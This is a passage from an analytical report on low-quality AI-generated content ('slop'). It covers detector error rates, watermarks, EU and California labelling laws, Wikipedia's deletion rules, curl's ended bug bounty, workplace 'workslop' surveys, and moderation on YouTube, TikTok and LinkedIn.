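| 4% | 3,920 | 67% |
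| 1% | 980 | 34% |
| 0.1% | 98 | 5% |
| 0.01% | about 10 | 0.5% |

If a detector with a 1% false positive rate checks 100,000 essays, a third of the essays it flags can be written by humans, because there are 49 times as many human essays as AI ones. If models had written half the essays, only about 1% of the flagged essays would be written by humans, although the detector would still wrongly flag 500.

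A writer's chance of being falsely flagged at least once also grows with each submission. At a 1% false positive rate, a student who submits 20 essays has an 18% chance of at least one false flag, assuming the errors are independent.

A detector that flags no human texts in a test may still have a false positive rate above zero. Pangram and GPTZero each flagged none of the 495 human texts in Epoch AI's test, but their true rates could still be as high as about 0.6% (the upper limit at 95% confidence), which would mean roughly 590 honest essays wrongly flagged at this university. Pangram's result of no false positives on 9,687 texts lowers its limit to about 0.03%, or 30 essays, provided that the students write like the people in the test.

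### Organization Science's submissions

An accurate authorship score might be a useful clue to quality if AI-written texts were usually worse. The most detailed evidence comes from *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026), which ran Pangram on the abstracts of 6,957 submissions to the journal *Organization Science* from January 2021 to February 2026.

The editors say submissions to the journal grew 42% from a period they describe as before ChatGPT, but that period runs to November 2023 and includes the chatbot's first year. They attribute nearly all the growth to AI because submissions with low AI scores fell while those with higher scores rose. Some of that shift must come from authors who would have submitted anyway and now use AI to write their papers, so the number of AI-assisted papers is higher than the number of extra papers AI produced.

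The journal's editors can reject a paper at once, which is called desk rejection, or send it to reviewers. The best outcome for most new submissions is an invitation to revise and resubmit. After ChatGPT's release, the results were:

| AI score of abstract | Papers | Desk rejected | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15% | 2,754 | 43.7% | 11.9% |
| 15–30% | 771 | 38.9% | 13.1% |
| 30–70% | 717 | 56.8% | 5.6% |
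| Over 70% | 473 | 69.6% | 3.2% |

The score clearly helps predict how a paper will fare. If a desk rejection counts as a sign of a poor paper, a filter that rejected every paper with a score above 70% would have had a precision of 69.6%, compared with 47.5% for rejecting papers at random. But its recall would have been only 15%, because 1,911 of the 2,240 desk-rejected papers scored lower. More than half of the desk-rejected papers were in the lowest band.

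Lowering the cutoff to 30% would raise recall to 33% and reduce precision to 62%. It would also throw out 454 papers that the editors thought worth reviewing, including 55 that received an invitation to revise.

Outcomes do not change steadily with the score, either. Papers in the 15–30% band did slightly better than those with almost no sign of AI, although the difference in invitations to revise could be chance. *More Versus Better* itself scored 8.8%, and Pangram classified it as fully human, although Gartenberg and colleagues had used AI to outline sections, find phrasing and write code. They then revised the text extensively by hand.

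### Why the rejected papers scored higher

The association does not show that AI writing caused the rejections. Teams based entirely in countries where English is not the main language were desk-rejected more often whether or not they used AI, and they may also use it more. When Gartenberg and colleagues adjusted for this, the estimated gap in desk rejection between papers scoring 0 and 1 fell from about 27 to 19 percentage points. When they compared papers by the same author, the effect of AI on decisions was no longer statistically significant.

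That result suggests that much of the difference comes from which authors use AI heavily, though comparing papers by the same author may also leave too few cases to detect a modest effect. The editors suggest that authors with weak papers may turn to AI as a last resort. They also found that the business schools that most increased their output in a list of prestigious journals after a 2005 ranking later submitted more AI-assisted papers than comparable schools did. A detector's results could therefore reflect pressure to publish as well as the quality of the work.

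The study's direct measures of writing gave mixed results. Abstracts with high scores contained more jargon and did much worse on Flesch Reading Ease, a formula based on sentence and word length. However, they had less hedging and more specific details, such as numbers. None of these measures assesses whether an argument is sound.

Admissions essays show the opposite pattern. Isley and colleagues studied 7,462 applications to the master's program, which banned AI from 2023. They had a language model grade the essays, with weights based on admissions officers' ratings. Quality improved after ChatGPT's release, mostly in grammar, style and clarity, and AI-written essays were stronger on average. A filter that rejected essays with high detector scores would have removed many of the better ones. The grader might have favoured AI prose, as other LLM judges do, but its scores agreed fairly well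 with the officers' (correlation 0.70).

The program still admitted applicants with AI-written essays less often. After adjusting for essay quality and other differences, the researchers estimated that each AI-written essay lowered an applicant's chance of admission by 2.6 percentage points. In a separate experiment, officers could partly recognise AI writing and gave lower ratings to essays they suspected, even after adjustment for measured quality. Gartenberg and colleagues think their journal's editors were unlikely to have recognised AI papers, but if some did, the rejection rates would partly reflect dislike of AI.

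Pangram also did little better than guessing in the writing-quality tests by Chakrabarty and colleagues, except on pairs where authorship alone determined the answer. A high detector score may be a reason for an editor to read a submission carefully, but the editor has to base the decision on that reading.

### Watermarks and provenance metadata

Detectors infer a text's origin from its style. Watermarks and provenance metadata instead record the origin when someone creates the content.

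A common text watermark uses a secret key to divide the possible next tokens into two groups at each step. The model picks tokens from the favoured group slightly more often, and anyone with the key can count the favoured tokens. If half of all tokens are favoured, an unmarked text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 of them, give or take 7, so a count of 130 would be very unlikely by chance. Paraphrasing replaces many of the tokens and weakens the signal. Watermarks for images and sound hide a similar pattern in the pixels or the audio.

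Provenance metadata is information attached to a file, such as which program made it and when. A digital signature can show whether anyone has altered this record, but a screenshot doesn't preserve it. Many tools also never add a record or watermark, so a missing one doesn't prove that a person made something. A record or watermark identifies the tool, but doesn't show whether the result is accurate or worth reading.

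### Labelling duties since 2 August 2026

Two laws that require disclosure of AI content began to apply on the same day. Neither sets a quality standard, but the European law takes into account whether a person has checked a text.

The transparency rules in Article 50 of the EU AI Act cover deepfakes and some text. Anyone who uses AI to generate or manipulate text and publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose the use of AI. The European Commission says this duty falls on the organisation, not on the individual journalists or designers who work for it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig reports that the Commission's draft guidelines defined public interest broadly enough to include health, consumer protection and cultural developments.

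The publisher does not have to disclose AI use if the text has had human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. This exemption depends on accountability for the text rather than its quality. A health website can publish an AI-written article full of padding and stock phrases without a label if a doctor has reviewed it and the publisher takes responsibility for it, whereas a well-written, accurate article that nobody reviewed needs a label.

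This is close to the "unreviewed" half of Willison's definition of slop. A European newspaper that printed an AI-generated supplement like the one in the *Chicago Sun-Times* could not rely on the exemption if nobody had reviewed it. But readers can infer from a label only that the publisher may not have checked the article, and an unlabeled article may still be poor. Readers may also struggle to tell whether a reviewer checked every claim or only skimmed the page. According to Greenberg Traurig, the draft guidelines interpreted the exemption narrowly. That would make a token review harder to defend.

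The *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) puts its duties on the companies that provide the AI systems. An amendment by the California Legislature (2025) postponed its start from January to August 2026. It applies to systems that are publicly accessible in California and have more than a million monthly visitors or users, and it requires their providers to do three things:

- Offer users a visible label that is clear, conspicuous and as hard to remove as is technically feasible.
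- Put a hidden disclosure in the content.
- Provide a free tool that checks whether their own system made or altered a file.

These duties cover images, video and audio but not text, according to TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative*. The law would therefore require a hidden disclosure in a carefully made AI film from a covered system but none in a content farm's generated articles. The Act has no equivalent of the European exemption for reviewed text, so its disclosures indicate only where a file came from.

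## Rules at Wikipedia, software projects and workplaces

The European exemption for reviewed text depends on a review before publication, and the publisher knows whether that happened. Wikipedia's volunteers, software maintainers and office workers receive text from other people and usually have to guess whether anybody checked it. Some have written rules based on what they can observe instead.

### Wikipedia's quick deletion of unreviewed articles

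Deleting a Wikipedia article normally requires a consensus after a seven-day discussion. In August 2025 editors of the English edition adopted an exception, criterion G15, for AI-generated pages that no human had reviewed. An administrator can delete a page without the discussion if it contains either of the following:

- Text meant for the person who prompted the model, such as "Here is your Wikipedia article on" or a remark about when the model was last trained. In the wording that coyotino reposted on the discussion site Lemmy, this is "communication intended for the user".
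- False references, because the cited work does not exist or concerns something else. Slashdot's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles* gives the example of beetle research cited in a computer science article.

A chatbot's reply left in an article and an invented reference are both evidence that nobody reviewed the page. According to Heise's *Wikipedia responds to AI flood with new rapid deletion policy*, the people who wrote the rule reasoned that a submitter who leaves in a chatbot's reply has not even proofread the article. Anyone who had looked up an invented reference would have failed to find it. An administrator can check for these faults without judging whether the prose is vague or the tone is wrong. Even the professional editors hired by Shaib and colleagues disagreed on those questions.

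The policy's other aim was speed. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Editors Adopt 'Speedy Deletion' Policy for AI Slop Articles* quotes the argument that if people can generate bogus content quickly, Wikipedia needs a way to delete it just as quickly. A week of discussion about an article that took a minute to generate uses far more of the volunteers' time than the submitter's.

The rule probably has high precision but low recall. A submitter can escape it by deleting the chatbot's greeting and making sure every cited work exists and is on the right subject, even if none of them supports the article.

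Wikipedia's editors also keep a much longer list of signs of AI writing, including heavy use of em dashes, promotional words such as "breathtaking", and curly quotation marks. According to Wikipedia's page on signs of AI writing, G15 uses only the most objective signs. The others give editors a reason to look more closely but are not enough on their own for speedy deletion. The page also warns against relying solely on AI detectors and against treating the signs as the problems to fix. Replacing the em dashes but leaving an unsupported claim in place makes a bad article harder to find.

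### The ban on generated article text

In November 2025, English Wikipedia added a guideline against using language models to write new articles from scratch. It did not cover additions to existing articles, and many editors saw it as a placeholder (Adair, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, 2026). Earlier attempts at a broader rule had failed. The administrator Chaotic Enby explained that contributors agreed on the need for change but found the proposals too vague or too rigid (Tech Newsday, *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content in articles, allows limited editing use*, 2026).

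On 20 March 2026, after a discussion among more than 40 editors, they adopted a ban on using language models to generate or rewrite article content. By then, reports about AI text were overwhelming the volunteers who handled them, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. The ban has two exceptions:

- Editors may ask a model to suggest corrections to their own writing and use some of them after human review, provided that the model adds no content of its own.
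- They may use a model to translate articles from another language's Wikipedia.

The first exception originally covered "refinements", but within a week the wording had narrowed to "basic copyedits", as quoted in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026). Even copy-editing is risky, because a model can change a sentence's meaning so that the cited source no longer supports it.

Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models bans the practice because the resulting text often violates the site's core content policies, including the requirement that sources support what an article says. These violations take a long time to find. Suppose a generated article about a bridge has 40 references, all to real engineering reports. If checking each one takes five minutes, a volunteer needs more than three hours to find out whether the reports support the article.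 G15 would not apply, since the reports exist and are about bridges. The ban lets editors reject the article without finding every error.

The price is that the ban also covers good AI text. The two rules give different results for several invented articles:

| Article | Can an administrator delete it under G15? | Does the March 2026 ban allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| AI-written, cites a book that does not exist | Yes | No |
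| AI-written, cites real books that do not support it | Probably not | No |
| AI-written, and a person checked every claim | No | No |
| Human-written, accurate but padded | No | Yes |
| Human-written, with a model's spelling corrections that the writer checked | No | Yes |

It is also harder to prove how a page was written than to prove that a reference is false, because the finished page may show no trace of the method. Since September 2026, Wikipedia's visual editor has warned users who paste text containing metadata from a major chatbot, but users could avoid the warning by retyping the text.

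Wikipedia editors can also judge a contributor's record. Under the site's presumptive removal rule, once editors have established that someone has a history of AI use, they may assume that a series of that person's contributions breaks the rules. They can then revert the edits without reviewing each one, and can propose deleting pages that have no other significant contributor. This will remove some accurate work. Anyone who wants to restore material must first review it, which may mean checking the sources, rewriting the text and deciding whether it belongs in the article.

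### curl and the end of its bug bounty

curl is a program and code library for transferring data over the internet, and phones, cars and televisions all contain it. In April 2019 the project introduced a bug bounty, a scheme that pays people for reporting security flaws. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder and lead developer, announced its end in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026), a post on his blog. It stopped on 31 January 2026, in what Stenberg called an attempt to reduce "terror reporting".

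Junk bug reports to the curl project increased sharply during 2025, and many described flaws that a model had made up. The share of reports that the curl team confirmed as real vulnerabilities fell below its 2024 level. In a new policy, quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the team blamed the bounty for giving people "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith". A false report can earn money only if it fools the maintainers, but sending one takes so little effort that even a small chance of payment makes it worth trying.

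curl's maintainers did not object to AI as such. In August 2025 a Google team using an AI agent reported a genuine vulnerability. Soon afterwards the researcher Joshua Rogers sent more than 200 possible problems, found mostly with an AI code analyser, and the maintainers made about 50 fixes from that first list. By January, Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports, according to a Swedish news site quoted in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*. The project's threat to "ban you and ridicule you in public" was for people who wasted its time with bad reports, whatever tools they used.

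When the bounty ended, curl also moved its security reports from HackerOne, a platform for handling them, to GitHub. Stenberg soon called the move a mistake in *curl security moves again* (2026), and in March the project returned to HackerOne without restoring the payments. Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), published that April, describes a complete change since then: slop was no longer a problem, though reports were arriving faster than ever. Combined with a later post, it gives this picture:

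| Period | Rate of reports | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Baseline | About 15% |
| 2025 | More than double | Lower |
| Spring 2026 | Four to five times the baseline | 15–16% |

The maintainers' job did not get easier when report quality recovered. For every 100 reports curl received in 2024, about 15 described real vulnerabilities and 85 did not. In 2026, reports arrived at 4.5 times that rate and 15.5% were confirmed, so the same length of time would bring 450 reports, about 70 of them real and 380 not. More of those 380 now identify ordinary bugs, but someone still has to read them all. Each real vulnerability also needs a patch and a public advisory. By May, Stenberg was spending nearly all his time on security reports, and his wife had become concerned about his working hours.

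It is hard to tell how much ending the bounty helped, because the reporting platform also changed twice and AI tools improved within the same few months. When Stenberg asked other developers on Mastodon, people from more than two dozen projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, reported the same trend. This suggests that better tools explain much of the change, since those projects had not all just cancelled a bounty. But Stenberg called the poll unscientific, and developers who had not seen the trend had less reason to answer.

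The figures for AI use are also Stenberg's assessment. He judged from the reports' wording, their length and the very detailed duplicates that different people sent that almost every recent report involved AI. Reporters rarely say which tool they used. The confirmation rate is firmer evidence because it depends on whether the flaw exists, not on who or what found it.

In *ignore the slop*, a later post, Stenberg rejects the word "slop" for these reports because they are usually correct, "even if much too wordy". They are often repetitive and hundreds of lines long. AI tools still misjudge which bugs are security problems. In May 2026 curl received an analysis by Anthropic's Mythos model that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of checking, the curl team accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability, classed another as an ordinary bug and dismissed the other three as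 false alarms.

### The workslop survey

Office workers rarely have a test for slop as clear as whether a software vulnerability exists. In the best-known attempt to measure slop at work, the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford University's Social Media Lab surveyed 1,150 full-time American desk workers in August and September 2025. The survey popularised the term "workslop".

The survey asked whether people had received work that they believed was AI-generated and that looked complete, but was "unhelpful, low quality, and/or seems like the sender didn't put in enough effort". BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop* reports these results:

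- 40% of workers had received workslop in the past month.
- They estimated that 15.4% of all the work they received was workslop.
- Each incident took an average of 1 hour 56 minutes to deal with.
- The cost came to $186 a month for each affected worker, or about $9 million a year for a company of 10,000.

The last figure comes from multiplying the others: 10,000 × 40% × $186 × 12 is about $8.9 million. But all of them depend on recipients' memories and guesses about whether AI had made the work, how little effort the sender had put in, and how long they themselves had spent on it. Someone who dislikes a colleague may judge that colleague's work more harshly.

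Collins (2025), in *Is there an AI workslop problem?*, objects that the cost estimate lacks a comparison with work done without AI. A person who sends a careless AI report might have written an equally careless one by hand. The survey also counted bad AI work but not the time that good AI work saved.

BetterUp's own figures support this objection. BetterUp's *The hidden cost of AI "workslop"* gives a slightly different average, 1 hour 51 minutes, and reports that this was only about 20 minutes longer than if the sender had done the work without AI. If the true extra time is 20 minutes, the monthly cost falls from $186 to about $33, and the annual cost from $9 million to about $1.6 million. These lower estimates still don't account for any time the senders saved.

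Estimates of how many people send workslop depend on the method of counting. BetterUp reports that 53% of workers admitted sending at least some. Axios' *AI "workslop" sabotages productivity, study finds* (2025) gives a figure of 18% for those who use AI at work.

BetterUp also has a commercial interest in the results. It sells coaching, and it recommends its services at the end of the page that presents the $9 million estimate. On the same page, it claims that team trust "reduces workslop by 61%". A survey taken at one time cannot establish that trust has this effect, because receiving bad work might reduce trust.

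The research team's more careful preprint, *Workslop* (Liebscher, Lee and colleagues, 2026), surveyed a representative sample of 962 desk workers. It found that 38% had received workslop from colleagues, which took up about 3.4 hours a month, and that 52.7% had sent some. Senders were more likely to trust AI highly, to have little say over whether they used it, and to feel unsafe raising problems at work. These results are close to the earlier ones, but they come from the same partnership and also rely on self-report.

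Lockey and Gillespie (2025) provide independent evidence in *AI 'workslop' is creating unnecessary extra work*. In their international survey, 66% of employees who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without evaluating it. This shows that skipping the review is common, but not how much of the output was bad.

### When is it wrong to pass on workslop?

De Fine Licht (2026), in *AI Workslop*, argues that a recipient can infer little about the sender from a bad AI document, because a lazy employee and a conscientious but untrained one could send the same report. Silbey and Hartzog include negligible effort in their definition of slop, whereas de Fine Licht defines workslop by the output and the tool, and asks separately whether sending it was wrong.

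An employee might generate a comparison of suppliers with AI and forward it without reading it, and a colleague might then spend four hours discovering that two of the suppliers do not exist.

- **Severity.** Four hours is a substantial burden. If the colleague had lost five minutes, the reason against sending the report would be weak.
- **Avoidability.** A short check would have exposed the invented suppliers. The case changes if a manager demanded the report within ten minutes and required the use of AI.
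- **Redundancy.** The invented suppliers came from the model, so its use added a new harm. If the employee knew nothing about the subject and would have written an equally useless report by hand, some of the harm would have happened anyway.
- **Harm and benefit.** Time saved by the sender does not cancel out time lost by the colleague, because the reason not to harm someone is generally stronger than the reason to produce an equal benefit.

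On this account, sending workslop is wrong when it imposes a substantial and nonredundant burden that the sender could have prevented without excessive sacrifice. It can be acceptable when the harm is minor, when working conditions make it unavoidable, or when colleagues have agreed to exchange rough drafts.

De Fine Licht's most controversial claim is that sending workslop can occasionally be required. This applies only when limited AI output is the only way to avert a serious harm, the sender has no feasible way to refuse or get help, and outsiders face no grave risk. For example, an employee might have to generate a routine internal report with AI to spend the evening on an urgent safety problem. A doctor could not use the same argument to justify unchecked clinical notes, because patients have not agreed to the risk.

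Even the employee could add "I have not checked this" to the report in seconds, which would warn the colleague, so sending a labelled draft is usually the least harmful choice. BetterUp's definition of workslop requires that the work "masquerades as good work", which a draft that admits its gaps hardly does. The claim therefore seems to apply mainly where even an honest label would cause serious trouble.

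Employees who wrongly submit slop do not always deserve blame. An overloaded employee may have had no realistic alternative, and an untrained one may not have known that the report was bad. Managers set the deadlines, decide who gets training and sometimes require AI use, so de Fine Licht gives them much of the responsibility. De Fine Licht recommends that employers first address workloads and training, then give feedback on what a particular document lacked. Sanctions are only for high-stakes work or repeated, deliberate offloading, after the employer has addressed its own part in the problem.

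### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What someone has to establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Quick deletion | The page contains chatbot text or a false reference | A careful submitter can remove the evidence |
| Ban on generated text | A model wrote the text | It excludes accurate text, and authorship is hard to prove |
| Ending rewards | Nothing about any single submission | Honest contributors lose their pay too |
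| Holding the sender responsible | Who sent the work | The sender may have lacked the time or skill to check it |

A ban suits Wikipedia better than it would suit most offices. Wikipedia's volunteers have no deadlines, so they can choose not to submit an article if they lack time to check its sources, but employees often have to submit their work anyway. De Fine Licht warns that blanket bans and AI detectors at work can push people to hide their use of AI, which would make them less likely to label a rough draft honestly.

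If the sender is responsible for a text, nobody has to determine whether a person or an AI wrote it. A draft policy for OpenWrt, an open-source project that makes software for internet routers, would let contributors use AI but hold them responsible for the accuracy and sourcing of what they post (*Can we ban AI for creating Wiki pages?*). curl's maintainers apply a similar standard to themselves. They use AI tools to review code, but people approve every change and take responsibility for it. In a company, the same rule can be unfair. If an employee must sign a report that the deadline left no time to read, they can be blamed for errors they had no chance to catch.

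These remedies do little about the reports that curl receives now. Deleting or banning them would leave real vulnerabilities unfixed, curl no longer has a bounty to remove, and the senders can truthfully vouch for their findings. Stenberg asks only that a person write a first paragraph briefly explaining the problem, then attach the full report.

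## Enforcement on video, music and social platforms

Staff at large platforms cannot watch everything that people post. Users upload more than 20 million videos to YouTube every day, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube clarifies that creators can’t monetize “generic or repetitive content”* (2026). Platforms therefore depend on software, spot checks and user reports. They look for suspicious account behaviour, lack of originality, bad reactions from users, and AI authorship.

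### How much slop do people see?

Two investigations from 2025 produced figures for TikTok, Instagram and YouTube, though both counted more than slop.

In June 2025 the research group AI Forensics searched TikTok and Instagram for 13 hashtags about Donald Trump, Volodymyr Zelensky, the Pope, health and history, in English and in the languages of Spain, Germany and Poland. Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, explain that they studied search results because a personal feed depends heavily on what the user has already watched. They opened new accounts that appeared to be in the three countries and examined the top 30 results for each search. Two people independently checked each result for AI imagery without seeing its caption or any AI label. After a practice round, they disagreed about 4% of the time and discussed each disagreement.

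| Search | Results checked | Results with AI imagery | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok, 16 June | 720 | 183 | 25% |
| TikTok, 26 June | 690 | 161 | 23% |
| Instagram, 18 June | 690 | 19 | 3% |

Some posts appeared in several searches and count more than once. For Instagram, Stanusch and colleagues report a share of 4.9% in their text, but their counts for the three countries add up to 19 of 690, or 2.8%.

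The shares also depend on the choice of hashtags. AI imagery appeared in 18% to 40% of TikTok results for history, depending on the country and date, but in only 3% to 17% of results for health. The researchers chose some subjects partly because AI images of them had already gone viral, which probably raised the overall figure.

The study counted any result that contained AI imagery, whatever its quality, so an animation of processes inside the body counted the same as a clip of Trump as a toddler. In the first TikTok search, about a third of the AI results also contained ordinary footage. The study mostly excluded real footage with an AI voice-over. The figure of about one in four therefore measures how often AI imagery appeared, and the share of slop could be much lower.

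Of 140 different AI videos on TikTok, 121 came from accounts whose ten latest posts all consisted of AI imagery. Stanusch and colleagues call these "agentic AI accounts" and describe them as partly or fully automated, but a person who posts AI clips by hand would meet the same definition. About half of the AI videos on TikTok had no AI label. Creators had added nearly all of the labels that did appear, and the researchers found only one that TikTok had applied itself.

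For its *AI Slop Report*, which uses data from October 2025, the video-editing company Kapwing opened a new YouTube account to see what a new user is shown. Among the first 500 Shorts (YouTube's short vertical videos), it counted 104 AI-generated videos (21%) and 165 "brainrot" videos (33%).

Kapwing defines brainrot as compulsive, nonsensical, low-quality video that is "often generated with AI", so some of the 165 brainrot videos may have been made entirely by people. Kapwing does not say how many of the 104 AI videos were also brainrot, so the share of the feed in at least one group could be anywhere from 33% to 54%. Some of the 104 may have been made with care, so AI slop made up at most 21% of the feed.

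Kapwing tested only one account, and a feed changes with what its user watches, so another new account might have received far more or far fewer of these videos. Kapwing also could not tell whether YouTube's recommendations favoured them or people were uploading a lot of them.

### Finding linked accounts

If most AI videos come from accounts that post little else, a platform can investigate accounts instead of individual videos. Google researchers describe a system for this in a paper that Google lists in two versions, with different authors and abstracts. The version by Liu, Orten and colleagues (2026), *Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse*, reports results from "a major Online Video Platform". It doesn't name the platform, though Google owns YouTube.

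Older moderation software often compares a new file with files that moderators have already banned. That fails when a spammer uses generative AI to make each video slightly different. The new system starts with the people behind the videos:

1. A "bot-net detector" estimates which accounts are related and groups them into clusters. The abstracts do not list its signals, but shared payment details or identical upload times would be plausible ones.
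2. A classifier looks for patterns typical of synthetic spam, to find the clusters where such content is common.
3. Language models examine the content to recognise new kinds of spam that the classifier has not learned.
4. The platform closes the channels in the clusters that the system has identified.

Retraining a whole language model for every new kind of spam would be expensive, so the researchers use two cheaper methods. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the model's existing weights, the numbers it learned in training, unchanged and trains a small addition to them. A table of weights with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, for example, has about 16.8 million entries. LoRA can adjust all of them by adding the product of two narrow tables, one 4,096 by 8 and the other 8 by 4,096, so it trains only about 65,500 numbers, or 0.4% as many. The second method, automatic prompt optimization, uses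 software to try different instructions for the model and keep those that work best.

The version by Liu, Tan and Liu (2026), *Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse*, describes much the same system but different evidence:

| | Version with four authors | Version with three authors |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Identify and terminate clusters | Identify and triage clusters |
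| Evidence | Six months of use on a platform | A test on 16,250 candidate channels a week, in six categories of abuse |
| Main result | 50,000 clusters terminated, containing 130,000 channels | 74% of cases routed automatically |
| False positive rate | Not given | Below 0.05% |
| Saving in staff time | About 83 hours of review, with half as much human review | Over 1,100 hours a week, with investigations up to 50% faster |

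The termination figures and the error rate therefore never appear together. Even if nearly all of the 16,250 candidates were legitimate, an error rate below 0.05% would mean wrongly flagging at most about eight of them a week.

The same rate is not enough to calculate how many of the 130,000 terminations were mistakes. As in the example of the university's essays, that depends on how many legitimate cases the system examined, which neither abstract gives for the terminations. The low rate comes from a test, and the platform may have used different thresholds or more human review when it closed channels. Neither abstract includes an estimate of how much synthetic spam the system missed.

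The terminated clusters averaged only 2.6 channels each, and two channels can look related for innocent reasons. A couple might run separate cookery and gardening channels from the same computer, or a small company might publish its videos in three languages. The content checks should protect them if their videos look nothing like synthetic spam, but a company that dubs its videos with AI voices would be less protected.

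Other companies also act on account behaviour. Spotify removed 75 million bulk uploads and duplicate songs in 12 months, according to *Over 1 million people clicked LinkedIn’s ‘seems like AI slop’ button* (Rogelberg, 2026). That total may include songs made without AI, since a person can upload the same recording many times. *LinkedIn adds a ‘seems like AI slop’ button* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in a few months LinkedIn blocked billions of attempts to post automated comments.

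These checks avoid arguments about taste, because a moderator can establish that a program posted 10,000 comments without deciding whether any of them was good. But the checks don't measure quality, so they miss anyone who posts bad AI videos by hand from a single account.

### YouTube's test of originality

YouTube's main rule about slop determines which creators can earn a share of advertising revenue through its partner program. Kapwing estimates that Bandar Apna Dost, an Indian channel about a realistic AI monkey in human situations, could earn $4.25 million a year. The estimate applies an average advertising rate to public view counts, so the channel's real income may be very different.

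In July 2025 YouTube renamed its rule on "repetitious content" as a rule on "inauthentic content". YouTube defined this as mass-produced or repetitive content, including videos that seem to follow a template with little variation. Videos may share a format if the substance of each one differs. YouTube accepts the same introduction every week, or a series in which each episode discusses a different subject in detail. It does not accept readings of other people's articles, existing songs with the pitch changed, or slideshows with hardly any commentary.

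The policy mentions AI in only one example, about generic templates used without "the creator's original, authentic insights or perspective". According to PPC Land, YouTube told creators that using AI tools "will not affect channel monetization eligibility". A well-made AI documentary can therefore earn money, but nearly identical slideshows cannot, even if a person films them by hand. The policy separates authorship from quality better than most definitions of slop do.

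In July 2026 YouTube renamed the rule again and set out three categories, which Tubefilter describes:

- **Generic or repetitive content**, such as characters who go through the same situation with the same outcome in every video.
- **Unsatisfying or off-putting content**, such as repeated scenes of animals in exaggerated danger, unrelated AI clips joined together to shock people, or realistic images of a celebrity death that never happened.
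- **AI personas on sensitive topics**, such as an AI "doctor" who recommends remedies or an AI "lawyer" who gives legal advice.

YouTube maintains that only its explanation of the policy changed. Search Engine Journal's *YouTube Explains What Can Stop A Channel Getting Paid* quotes Matt Halprin, YouTube's vice president of trust and safety, as saying there was "no change in our underlying policy at all". Halprin also said that channels with too much off-putting content could lose their pay whether or not they used AI. Only the rule on personas depends on AI. It concerns deception, because viewers may mistake the persona for a qualified human. A human actor who read out the same bad medical advice would not break that rule.

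YouTube's originality test could allow low-quality videos and exclude worthwhile ones. A channel could meet the variety requirement by publishing invented facts about a different animal every day, though it might still break another rule. Some good series are repetitive on purpose, such as daily recordings of the same bird table. YouTube asks whether the average viewer can clearly tell a channel's videos apart, but a birdwatcher might see differences that a casual viewer would miss.

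Reviewers cannot watch every video on a channel, so they may focus on its main theme, its newest and most viewed videos, the videos with the most watch time, and details such as titles and descriptions. Because the rule applies to whole channels, a creator whose popular videos look repetitive can also lose payment for carefully made ones.

When a channel loses payment, its videos normally stay on the site. But in January 2026 YouTube terminated 16 channels with a combined 35 million subscribers and 4.7 billion views, according to *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* (Constantin, 2026). *Seven platforms just agreed on one rule* (Gupta, 2026) attributes these terminations to the policy on inauthentic content. YouTube's terms allow it, in "exceptional circumstances", to close a channel for breaking the payment rules.

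### Creators who never show their faces

"Faceless" creators narrate over drawings, photographs or archive footage without appearing on screen. Some content farms use the same format because it is easy to automate. Constantin reports complaints from faceless creators who make everything themselves and believe that YouTube's recommendations now favour people on camera. These complaints do not show how many creators lost viewers or whether the campaign against slop was the cause. Tastes may have changed, or viewers may have become suspicious of the format.

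YouTube's payment rule on reused content, which covers people who build videos from existing material, could also put these creators at a disadvantage. YouTube gives "content that primarily features the uploading creator" as an acceptable example, and also allows borrowed material if the creator is visible or explains what they added. If reviewers cannot clearly tell that a creator made the content, they can stop payment for the whole channel.

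The policy allows faceless videos, but their creators have a harder time proving authorship. A historian who appears on camera between clips of old newsreels can easily show involvement, while one who edits the same newsreels and adds a voice-over must convince reviewers by other means, such as commentary that nobody could have copied. As AI voices improve, the voice-over alone becomes weaker evidence of a human author.

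### Asking users what looks like slop

YouTube is also testing a survey that asks viewers to rate AI slop on a five-point scale. Constantin reports doubts about its accuracy, because viewers who assume that every faceless video is AI-made might give human creators bad ratings. An average would also hide disagreement. If half the viewers of an absurd cat video choose 1 and half choose 5, the average is 3, the same as for a video everybody finds mediocre. The Reddit users Li and Banks studied disagreed in this way about AI videos that some of them enjoyed.

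LinkedIn added a "seems like AI slop" button on 30 July 2026. When a member uses it on a post, LinkedIn hides the post from their feed, according to Information Age. The company also uses the reports to adjust its software. Its chief product officer, Hari Srinivasan, wrote that "slop is hard to define and the definition changes", in a post quoted by Social Media Today.

Entrepreneur's *LinkedIn Is Fighting Back Against AI Slop* says LinkedIn is targeting generic AI posts and comments, automation tools, and videos designed to bait people into paying attention. Posts with original thought are supposed to do well even if the writer used AI. This distinction matters because AI text is common on the site. In July 2026, Pangram flagged more than 40% of long posts there as completely AI-generated, Rogelberg reports.

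More than a million people used the button in its first two weeks. Srinivasan also announced that views of what LinkedIn classified as AI slop had fallen 40% from a few weeks earlier. The fall may be real, but the button may not have caused it, because LinkedIn introduced other measures at about the same time. The figure also depends on LinkedIn's own classifier. If people who post slop learn to evade it, recorded views will fall even though members see as much slop as before.

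A million people is less than 0.1% of LinkedIn's 1.3 billion registered users, and those who report posts may be more hostile to AI than the rest. They may also report a post as slop because they dislike the politics of the colleague who wrote it, or because the writer's formal, second-language English sounds like a chatbot. These reports do little harm if LinkedIn only hides the post from the person who reported it, but they could do much more if LinkedIn uses them, without checking other evidence, to train software that ranks posts for everyone.

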